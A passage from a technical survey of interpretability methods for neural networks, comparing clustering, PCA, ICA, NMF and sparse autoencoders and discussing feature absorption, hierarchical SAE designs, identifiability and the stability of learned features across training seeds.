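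CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues (2023), replaces the clusters with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It cuts images into crops and records their activations after a ReLU, so every entry is zero or positive. NMF approximates the matrix of these vectors by a product DZ, where D and Z also have no negative entries. Each vector is therefore approximated by adding parts together, and no part can cancel another. A crop can then contain both "wheel" and "road", each with its own strength. If a concept mixes several things, CRAFT takes the crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which can split it into simpler concepts.

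### Principal and independent components

NMF and k-means solve the same approximate equation under different constraints, and other constraints give other classical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. Using PCA to find concepts means assuming that concepts are perpendicular and that the important ones account for the most variance. The first assumption fails under superposition, where concept directions overlap, and the second can fail because massive activations dominate the variance.

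PCA can fail even when the concepts are perpendicular. Suppose two unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions and equal strength, and each is active on 1% of tokens. The variance is then the same in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish the concept directions from any rotation of them. The shape of the distribution does distinguish them. Along either concept's direction, most tokens have the same value and a few lie far from it. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy such tails are and is zero for a Gaussian distribution. Here it is about 95 along each concept's direction and half that midway between them.

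Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. It subtracts the mean, rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, and then rotates the axes until the values along them are as far from Gaussian as possible. It assumes that concepts occur independently. If their strengths were Gaussian, the rescaled data would have the same distribution under every rotation, so ICA could not identify the right one.

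| Method | Constraint on the dictionary D | Constraint on the codes | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | none | a single 1, zeros elsewhere | each vector belongs to one group |
| PCA | perpendicular directions | uncorrelated | the important concepts vary most |
| ICA | no more directions than dimensions | independent, non-Gaussian | concepts occur independently |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries | vectors are sums of parts |
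| Semi-NMF | none | no negative entries | concepts add up, but a concept can lower a neuron's activation |

Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers gave up on ICA for language models too early, because the standard software often fails on these models' activations. The software reached a stable solution in only 2 of 12 layers on unprocessed vectors from GPT-2 Small. Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to length 1 and accepted a solution once 95% of its components had settled, which raised the number to 10. For layers that still failed, they asked for fewer components. Each fit used a million activation vectors, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE in Google's first Gemma Scope release.

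They drew 50 components at random from each of three models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and an annotator labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner. A second expert wrote new test sentences for the 127 labels and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other six. This expert had seen the original labels, so the check is weaker than an independent reading.

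The most non-Gaussian components also tended to need the least context. Liu and Han measured how many tokens of preceding text a component needs to respond, and this number correlated with kurtosis at −0.41 to −0.50. A component that responds to one word is easy to name from its top examples, so non-Gaussian directions may seem more interpretable partly because they respond to simpler patterns.

Liu and Han also compared ICA with publicly released SAEs. When a classifier could use only a few features to recognise, say, world news, ICA components did about as well as SAE latents and better than principal components. In another test, they deleted the features most associated with a topic and checked whether this impaired a probe for that topic more than probes for other topics. ICA did better with few deletions, but SAEs did as well, and sometimes better, with many. ICA returns at most as many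 components as the activation vector has entries, so a large deletion removes much of the representation. For the same reason, ICA cannot give every concept its own direction when a layer holds more concepts than dimensions.

### Groups of neurons

Activations in language models are often negative, which rules out NMF. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) keeps the codes non-negative but allows dictionary entries of either sign. Activations are still built by adding concepts, as in CRAFT, but a concept can now lower some neurons' values while raising others. A ReLU SAE also has non-negative codes and dictionary entries of either sign.

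Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to the neurons inside the MLP sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Unlike an SAE, their method limits how many neurons each feature can use. In the two larger models the limit was 1%, so a feature is a small group of neurons that are active together. The codes also show directly which tokens gave rise to each feature.

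The dataset was tiny by SAE standards. GPT-4o-mini wrote 200 sentences around 20 chosen concepts, and the researchers extracted between 100 and 400 features per layer. The factorisation used no labels, but concepts are easier to discover in text written to contain them than in ordinary text.

GPT-4o-mini then described each feature and wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. The feature's score was the logarithm of its average similarity to the activations of the first set divided by its average similarity to those of the second, so a positive score means that the feature responds more to its own concept. Over 75% of the features scored above zero. In Llama, the average fell from 2.99 at the first layer to 0.48 at the last. The scores were similar to or better than those of large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than those of SAEs with 100 latents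 that Shafran, Geiger and Geva trained on the same sentences. The second comparison is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because they found that such small SAEs were unstable to train.

They also amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF features beat both kinds of SAE and often beat directions computed from labelled sentences. The effects were still modest, with the combined rating averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 across the Llama layers tested.

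To see how features combine, the researchers factorised the dictionary itself, reducing 400 features to 200, then 100, then 50. On sentences about time, features for single weekdays in GPT-2 Small merged into features for the middle or end of the week, and then into a general "day of the week" feature. The weekday features shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases.

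A wider test on 873 sentences compared the tokens that merged features and their component features make more likely. In Llama, a merged feature promoted on average 46% of the tokens that its component features promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen features. In Gemma the figures were 37% and 0%. Shafran, Geiger and Geva take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy is in the MLP and is not an artefact of the method. But the second factorisation rebuilds the small features from the merged ones, so a merged feature resembles its components by construction, and random features are too weak a control to rule out this explanation. The weekday intervention is better evidence because the core and the day-specific neurons have different effects on the model's output.

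The experiments used 500 features or fewer. Barez and colleagues consider semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small tests but note that large-scale comparisons remain limited.

### Regions with directions of their own

Some researchers have gone back to clusters and given them more structure. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers, which describes an activation vector as

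x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz.

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, as in k-means, and the columns of Wₖ are a few directions along which vectors in that region vary. A vector's code consists of a region and a position within it. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one region covers films, and its directions separate genres. Another is centred on the word "National", and its directions correspond to the contexts in which the word appears. The model gives each vector a probability of belonging to each region, so a vector on a border can be represented using more than one region.

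The researchers trained such models on 100 million activation vectors from each of two layers in Llama and two in Gemma-2-2B. They used 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, and initialised the centres with k-means. In Gemma, using more regions made a larger share of them narrow, typically covering a single word. In Llama, most regions remained broad even at 32,000. Only the subspace spanned by a region's directions is meaningful, not the individual directions, because rotating them within that subspace describes the data equally well.

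A region can represent shapes that a single direction cannot. Several neighbouring regions can together trace a curve, such as the circle of weekdays, which an SAE splits across separate, unconnected latents. But if "French" shifts the vectors in both the dog region and the cat region, the model has to learn that shift twice, and nothing identifies the two as the same concept.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues report that moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model's text better than SAE features did in most settings, typically by a factor of two on their combined measure of coherence and fit to the concept. Their method also beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks that involved locating given variables in the activations. Steering towards a centre changes more of the activation than adding a direction does. It replaces the activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ,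 where μ is the centre, so α = 0.5 also halves everything else in x.

### When clusters are enough

Whether one label per vector is enough depends mainly on how many concepts are active at once. If a layer has many rare, independent concepts and an average of 0.1 are active per vector, only about 5% of the vectors with any active concept have more than one. If the average is 2, about 69% do. ACE gets close to the 0.1 case by cutting images into segments.

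A token in a language model can have several properties at once. Liu and Han examined four occurrences of "bank" in one paragraph. At the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers, the strongest components on the last occurrence were related to places, finance, companies, repetition and following the word "a". Clustering could group the token with other words for buildings, or with other repeated words, but it couldn't separate these properties.

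Clustering works best for listing the main groups in a limited set of data, as in the BERT study, when the analyst doesn't need to rebuild the activations or change one property at a time. The groups may not extend easily to new data, though. When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new words to the nearest centroid, the results were inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the annotated clusters did better, with a precision of 75%.

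Semi-NMF, ICA and mixtures of factor analysers have compared favourably with SAEs. These methods all describe an activation vector with more than a single cluster label, so their results don't carry over to plain k-means or Ward clustering.

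## Recovering hierarchies of concepts

An ordinary SAE can give independent concepts such as "French" and "dog" separate directions, but it handles pairs like "animal" and "dog" badly, because every dog is an animal. Its dictionary is flat, meaning nothing marks one latent as more general than another, and the sparsity penalty favors merging the general concept into the specific ones.

### How sparsity hides the general concept

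Suppose that the direction p represents "animal" and the direction c represents whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Both vectors have length 1, they are perpendicular, and the activation vector for a dog is their sum, p + c. Two different dictionaries can each rebuild this vector exactly.

| Directions in the dictionary | Code for a dog | L1 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
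| (p + c)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The merged latent has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents. It also suits a TopK SAE, because it leaves room for another active latent. Merging doesn't require a larger dictionary here. Ten species need eleven latents if "animal" has its own, and ten if every species latent includes the animal direction. Merging independent concepts requires more latents, because each combination needs its own, just as it needs its own centroid in k-means.

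The dictionary may still keep an "animal" latent for species that have no latent of their own. This latent must be inactive on dogs, because the merged latent already supplies p and adding it again would reconstruct the dog as 2p + c. A ReLU encoder can learn this exception. If the "animal" latent's encoder row is p − c, its activation is 1 on an animal without the dog component and 0 on p + c.

In this failure, called feature absorption, a general feature does not fire on cases that a more specific feature covers. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give the example of a latent for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent. Someone who names the general latent from its top examples will not notice that it misses "Lily".

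In feature splitting, an SAE learns latents for several specific concepts but none for the general concept that covers them. For example, it might have one latent for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation. Larger dictionaries tend to split features more.

Researchers usually measure both failures with a spelling test that Chanin and colleagues introduced in 2024. They train a linear probe to recognise a token's first letter, then look for latents that detect the same letter. Absorption is the share of cases in which those latents miss the letter. Researchers count a letter as split if an extra latent raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. The test is convenient because the correct answer is always known, but results for first letters may not apply to concepts such as "animal".

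A sparsity penalty can also erase the specific concepts. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for this case, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. Suppose that k children are active at once, that each has a component of length α of its own, and that every active latent costs λ. Coding the children separately costs kλ. A single shared latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of kα², so it is cheaper when

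λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two children and about 1.1 for ten. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, the gap between parent and child directions followed the predicted ordering, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. The correlations were almost as strong on word families held back for testing. These correlations support the predicted trend more than the exact threshold.

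### The geometry of "animal" and "dog"

The example assumed that dogs differ from other animals in a direction perpendicular to "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that this should hold at a language model's last step, where it turns an activation vector into probabilities for the next token. Each token y has a vector g(y), and the model favours tokens whose vectors have a large inner product with the activation. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation changes the log-odds between two tokens by

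ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

Park and colleagues require the "animal" vector to make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. By the formula, it must then have the same inner product with "dog", "cat" and every other animal word. It is therefore perpendicular to the difference between any two of them. For a general concept w and a more specific concept z, they derive

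ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

The vector for a specific concept, such as "mammal", is the vector for the more general concept, "animal", plus a part perpendicular to it. The vectors for alternatives form the corners of a polytope whose edges are perpendicular to the general concept's vector. For mammal, bird, reptile and fish, the polytope is a tetrahedron. These relationships hold after the token vectors are rescaled to have equal variance in every direction.

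To test the theory, the researchers took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each concept's vector in Gemma-2B from 70% of its words. The projections of the other 30% onto that vector were close to the predicted value, while those of random words were close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, the projections of the held-out words fell to zero too. Adding a parent's vector substantially shifted the odds between the parent categories but left the odds between the children unchanged. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. Because WordNet supplied the groups of words, the study tests a geometry and does not discover concepts.

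Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the perpendicular directions and polytopes are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and that random inputs give similar results. A small case shows how this can happen. Take four perpendicular unit vectors for four meaningless words, call all of them "animals" and the first two "dogs", and represent each group by its average:

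animal = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), dog = (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0).

Their difference, (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4), is exactly perpendicular to "animal" only because one list contains the other. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than an average, but their word lists are nested in the same way. Their result on held-out words is harder to dismiss, because it disappeared when they shuffled the vectors.

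Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept the pattern but trace it to simple word statistics. They found that words closer together in WordNet's tree appear together more often in text, and that this tendency decays roughly exponentially with distance. They proved that embeddings built from such statistics on an idealised tree separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a tree of organisms, the second principal component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

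The token vectors of Gemma 2B fitted these predictions much better than a version with shuffled labels. Embeddings computed only from the fitted decay curve also reproduced the nearly perpendicular difference between child and parent. The geometry is therefore weak evidence that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, although the model may still use this geometry. Nava and Wyart's theory covers word embeddings, but not transformer training or words with several meanings.

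Park and colleagues left out intermediate layers, which SAEs are usually applied to. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) criticizes this omission and extends the study to those layers and to names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as an instance of "baseball player". *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.72 between parent and child across layers, with the difference between them nearly perpendicular to the parent. The cosine is 0.71 both between p + c and p in the dog example and for the meaningless averages above, so such figures are convincing only if random nested groups don't produce them.

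If the geometry does hold, it makes absorption easy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. When each species is a corner of a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a flat boundary can separate any one species from the rest, so an "animal" latent can always learn to exclude dogs. If dogs lay in the middle of the other animals, no ReLU latent could fire on all the others but not on dogs. Even a group of latents that must all fire together could not pick out "animals except dogs", because the region where they all fire would include everything between the other animals.

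### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025 and named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training objective. The designer puts the latents in order and chooses several cut-off points m. The first m latents must then reconstruct the activation vector without help from the rest:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ‖².

Here D₁:ₘ contains the first m directions and z₁:ₘ their strengths. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to cover every specific concept, so it does best with general ones. Suppose it has room for one latent and the data contain ten equally common species, each with an activation equal to p plus a perpendicular part of its own, both of length 1. A latent for p leaves a squared error of 1 on every animal. A merged latent that fires only on dogs leaves no error on dogs but an error of 2 on the other species, so its average error over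 all ten is 1.8.

The loss also penalises absorption directly. If the "animal" latent did not activate on dogs, the small dictionary's error on dogs would rise from 1 to 2. Merging reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, so, ignoring shrinkage, it lowers the total loss only when λ is above about 1.7.

Cao and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE learned both the general and the specific features without absorption when Bussmann and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a known hierarchy. But the trained dictionary doesn't record which latent is the parent of which, so an analyst has to work that out afterwards.

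### A small dictionary for each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built these relationships into the SAE. They started from Park and colleagues' geometry, in which "corgi" is the sum of "dog" and whatever distinguishes corgis among dogs. Each latent of their hierarchical SAE has a small SAE attached to it, which runs only when that latent is among the k most active:

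x̂ = Σⱼ [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) ], summed over the k active latents.

The term zⱼdⱼ represents the general concept. The matrix Vⱼ projects the activation vector into a space of four or eight dimensions, the small SAE selects one of its 16 or 64 sublatents there, and Uⱼ maps the result back. The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the reconstruction from the general latents alone. Without the second error, the general latents might only switch on the small SAEs. Two other terms discourage redundant latents and encourage sparsity.

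The hierarchy adds little computation because each small SAE runs only when its general latent is active. With k = 32 and 16,000 general latents, for example, only 32 of the 16,000 small SAEs run for each token.

Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical SAE on a billion residual-stream vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, recorded on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the vectors better than a TopK SAE at every dictionary size tested. With 64 sublatents per latent, it matched a standard SAE that needed four times the compute. The comparison favours the hierarchical SAE in one respect, because each of its 32 active latents can add one active sublatent, so a code can have up to 64 active entries, compared with 32 in the standard SAE.

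The hierarchical SAE also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. In another test, Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. English and French shared on average 3.8 of the eight features in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the standard one. For French and Spanish, the figures were 5.1 and 4.4. The improvement was somewhat under one feature for every pair of languages.

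Some of the hierarchies look sensible. One latent responds to marriage in several languages, including the Hindi word "shaadi", and has sublatents for divorce and engagement. Another responds to the San Francisco Bay Area and has a sublatent for Stanford. In both cases, the sublatents respond to subjects related to the parent concept but not to kinds of it, so the relation is looser than the one between "dog" and "animal" in Park and colleagues' theory.

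Allowing only one sublatent per general latent to be active at a time works well for concepts such as dog breeds, since a dog is normally described by one breed. It works less well when several specific concepts under the same general concept apply at once, as in a sentence about both an engagement and a divorce.

### A tree of latents

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues keeps one dictionary but assigns each latent a parent at a lower level. A latent may fire only if its parent does:

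zᵢ* = zᵢ if the parent of i is active, and 0 otherwise.

Latents attached to the root of the tree can always fire. If "dog" is a child of "animal", the "dog" latent can fire only when the "animal" latent does, so the "animal" latent can't stay off for dogs without switching off "dog" too. The gate doesn't rule out absorption altogether, since a latent that merges "dog" and "animal" could still attach to the root.

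The training loss has the same cumulative form as in a Matryoshka SAE. If x̂ₜ is the part of the reconstruction that comes from level t, then

loss = Σₗ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖², summed over all levels l.

The loss requires each level to improve on the reconstruction from the levels before it. In an approximate calculation with one parent and one child, Cao and colleagues show that this loss pulls the parent's direction towards the child's concept. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, the child could reconstruct the concept alone, so its parent could be unrelated.

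No one knows the right tree in advance, so training has to find it. A child whose parent rarely fires gets few chances to learn and may die. For each parent, Cao and colleagues therefore add up the reconstruction loss over the tokens on which it fires, and they give more children to parents with larger totals. Suppose two parents have totals of 12 and 5, and there are four children to assign. If each parent gets two, the second parent's children have a share of only 2.5 each. Giving three to the first parent and one to the second raises the smallest share to 4, the highest possible. Every 3,000 to 10,000 training steps, the procedure moves dead children to parents that have fewer children than this rule allots. Halfway through training, it attaches any remaining dead latents to the root.

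In a four-level tree with 32 active latents, reassignment left almost no latents dead at any level, whereas 8% of those at the third level stayed dead without it. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a weakness of the design compared with other SAEs, and suggest replacing the strict gate with a softer one.

They compared the Tree SAE with three other SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using about 24,000 latents, with between 32 and 80 active. One of the three was the matching pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues, which picks one direction at a time. The table gives the results relative to an ordinary TopK SAE.

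| SAE | Absorption and splitting | Reconstruction | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | less | worse than the Tree SAE | similar |
| Tree | less | better | similar |
| Matching pursuit | more | best of the four | lower |

With 6,000 latents, the Tree SAE had less absorption and splitting than the Matryoshka SAE, but with 49,000 the two were about the same. Both had fewer redundant latents than the others, and the Matryoshka SAE had slightly fewer than the Tree SAE. The matching pursuit result is surprising because Costa and colleagues had proposed that method for hierarchical data, and on their artificial data it recovered structure that the Matryoshka SAE missed. Reconstructing a known artificial hierarchy well evidently doesn't guarantee less absorption in a language model.

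### False parents

Earlier work used co-activation to find parent and child features in a flat dictionary. It counted a general feature as the parent of a specific one if the general feature fired on nearly every token where the specific one fired. Cao and colleagues show that this rule produces false parents.

One latent in a two-level Tree SAE fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. The co-activation rule gives it at least three children. Two respond to particular expressions of time, but the third responds to political parties, with tokens such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It counts as a child because the "time" latent fires weakly on those tokens and the rule ignores strength. The problem is worse for latents that fire very often. One with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens, and the rule made it the parent of many unrelated latents.

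Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. They train a linear probe to detect when the child fires and treat the probe's direction d* as the child's true concept. The score for a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent),

which is high only if both dictionary directions point towards that concept. The political latent's pairing with "time" scored much lower than those of the two genuine children.

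Directions alone can also mislead. The probe for one genuine child, which responds to "Monday", matched a latent for number prefixes such as "mon-" and "poly-" more closely than it matched "time", although the prefix latent is not a more general version of "Monday". Cao and colleagues conclude that a pair should satisfy both conditions.

The main comparison used 100 candidate parents from each SAE and tested whether parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the child's probe. Substantially more pairs passed in the Tree SAE than in the other three. Pairs assigned by the tree passed slightly more often than pairs found by co-activation in the same SAE, but some assigned pairs still failed. Co-activation can't reveal these failures because the Tree SAE's gate prevents a child from firing without its parent, even if the two are unrelated.

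### Hierarchy in the analysing tool

The gates and nested losses are part of the SAE, which is a post-hoc method and leaves GPT-2 and Gemma unchanged. Even if a Tree SAE allows "dog" to fire only when "animal" does, GPT-2 may be able to represent "dog" without first representing "animal". The designer also chooses the number of levels and how many latents each one has. Cao and colleagues, for example, trained two-level and four-level trees on the same layer. Like agglomerative clustering, the method returns a hierarchy whether or not the network uses one. Predictions depend on the hierarchy only if someone builds a classifier that has to follow it.

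An analyst can also build a hierarchy from written descriptions of features, without returning to the activation vectors. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had GPT-5-mini describe 36,864 features of an existing SAE for the small language model SmolLM2, then grouped the features by the similarity of their descriptions. People can browse the resulting map from broad topics down to single features, for example from a region for punctuation to a feature for dashes. The map makes a large dictionary easier to search, but it doesn't remove any absorption in the SAE, and two features can be neighbours only because GPT-5-mini described them in similar words.

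## Does the recovered structure belong to the network or to the method?

A Tree SAE returns a tree for any network it analyses, so the tree shape is not evidence about the network, but the concepts in the tree may be. If "dog" is a unit of the network's own computation, a method should find it again when rerun or given a larger dictionary, and should not find it in an untrained network. Researchers have tested these predictions, and the mathematics of dictionary learning suggests that the results will be mixed.

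### What the data can determine

Suppose a dictionary D with codes z reconstructs every activation vector as Dz. For any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR with codes R⁻¹z reconstructs them equally well, since (DR)(R⁻¹z) = Dz. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't distinguish the true directions from arbitrary mixtures of them. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions rule out every alternative except trivial ones, such as the same directions in another order.

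Assuming that concepts occur independently is not enough to identify them from unlabelled data. Locatello and colleagues proved this in 2019 for unsupervised disentanglement, which tries to learn a representation where each coordinate stands for one independent factor of the data, such as an object's shape or colour. One can rescale two independent factors so that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and undo the rescaling. As in the Gaussian case where ICA fails, the rotation leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the new factors are also independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, even though each mixes both old factors. A generator that starts from the mixed factors and reverses these steps produces the same data as the original, so no method can distinguish the two generators using unlabelled data alone, however much is available.

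The proof allows any non-linear generator, so it doesn't rule out ICA, which assumes linear mixing. Dictionary learning relies on sparsity, together with a limit on how much the directions overlap. Let μ be the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between any two directions of length 1 in the dictionary. If a vector has a code with k non-zero entries and

μ < 1/(2k − 1),

then no other code with k or fewer entries rebuilds it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, rely on this classical condition. In the earlier example with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), μ is 0.8, so the guarantee covers only codes with one entry. The vector that misled matching pursuit, (2.6, 0.8), does in fact have two codes with two entries each.

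Large dictionaries easily fall outside the range where the condition guarantees a unique code. Any arrangement of 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions has some pair with an inner product of at least 0.0154. Even with the best arrangement, the condition covers at most 33 active directions, while many released SAEs use 50 or more. The condition describes the worst case, so a typical code may still be unique. But the condition also assumes that the dictionary is known. Recovering the dictionary as well requires data with enough different combinations of active directions, and training that finds the best solution.

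### Where training stops

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can get stuck. Suppose the data contain two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together, and the SAE has two latents. One latent fires with strength 1 on both features and has the decoder column (1/2, 1/2), while the other never fires. The SAE reconstructs both features as (1/2, 1/2), with a squared error of 1/2 on each. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error, although a dictionary with one latent per feature would have no error. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for every way of dividing the features into groups that an encoder can detect, as long as some latent responds to more than one feature.

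Tang and colleagues also show that zero reconstruction error doesn't guarantee recovery. With more latents than true features, the equations for perfect reconstruction have many solutions, and some of these contain none of the true directions. The proofs assume that features almost always occur alone, which isn't the case in a language model. Their synthetic benchmark is less restrictive, with 1,000 known directions in 768 dimensions, each active on 1% of inputs, so about ten are active at once. They trained dictionaries with 16,000 latents and counted a direction as recovered if its similarity to some latent's encoder direction exceeded 0.95.

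| Method | Directions recovered | Average similarity to the closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0.21 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0.24 |
| TopK SAE | 85% | 0.98 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 84% | 0.98 |
| Crosscoder | 56% | 0.94 |
| Transcoder | 24% | 0.84 |

Because the data fit the assumptions of dictionary learning exactly, the failures here come from the methods. As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions known in advance. On the benchmark, anchoring raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the other directions from 85% to 88%. On real image embeddings, they used the average vectors of labelled classes as anchors, so the method was no longer fully unsupervised.

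### The imprint of the objective

Even with perfect training, the objective would shape the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimum of the L1 objective must satisfy. One is that no feature in an optimal dictionary fires only when another does, unless the two have the same direction. A "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that fires on all dogs therefore can't both appear, which explains absorption and splitting. So the absence of such a pair in an ordinary SAE is not evidence that the network lacks the hierarchy.

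Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on the eighth block of GPT-2 small. He found no violating pair among the roughly 3,700 features that fired often enough on the kind of web text used for training. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia, on computer code or on other layers. On French text, a feature for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a feature for words like "as" was. The dictionary's separation of features therefore depended partly on the text.

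The number of latents can also depend on the text, even when the network represents a quantity in the same way. In a simplified case with a single varying quantity and a very small penalty, Dorrell shows that the optimum uses one latent if the quantity is active less than half the time, and two latents with opposite directions if it is active more often.

The objective also sets no natural limit on how finely a dictionary divides the data. Whenever two latents together reconstruct a vector, a single latent pointing in the vector's direction would do so with a lower L1 penalty. For (3, 4), the penalty was 7 with two latents and 5 with one. With enough latents, the optimum can give every data point its own direction, much like the infinitely large dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe.

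In 2025, Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries approach a fixed set of smallest units. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents added information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others were finer versions of latents it already had. They also trained a "meta-SAE", which decomposes the dictionary directions of an existing SAE. For example, it decomposed a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries therefore miss concepts and large ones include units that combine several concepts, so no size they tried gave a complete list of indivisible concepts.

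### Changing only the seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder columns gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

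Only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most similarities were either high or low, so the result doesn't come from many latents falling just below the threshold. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the trend suggested that some latents would always remain unique to one run.

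Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could recognise the passages that activated it with a score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short pieces of words, often in other languages. Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but each run missed some interpretable features that another run found.

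Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap in small ones trained on GPT-2. But stability doesn't imply correctness. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, the ReLU SAE recovered none of the known directions, while the TopK SAE recovered most. The two experiments used different data and settings, but a method can evidently repeat the same error with every seed.

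Whether this instability matters depends on what the unstable latents contribute. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. They tested several models, layers, dictionary sizes and kinds of SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Most of the unstable ones fired rarely, on surface details of the text, and contributed little individually.

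Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents can reflect structure that recurs across seeds. When they built synthetic data in which some features spanned several dimensions, SAEs with different seeds recovered the same subspace but divided it into different directions. In a plane, for example, one run may learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another may learn directions at 60, 180 and 300. Each set can reconstruct every vector in the plane with non-negative codes, but the closest directions from the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would count as shared under the test that Paulo and Belrose used.

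*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also warns that SAEs trained on different amounts of data can learn different features and still behave almost alike when put into the model.

### Networks that have learned nothing

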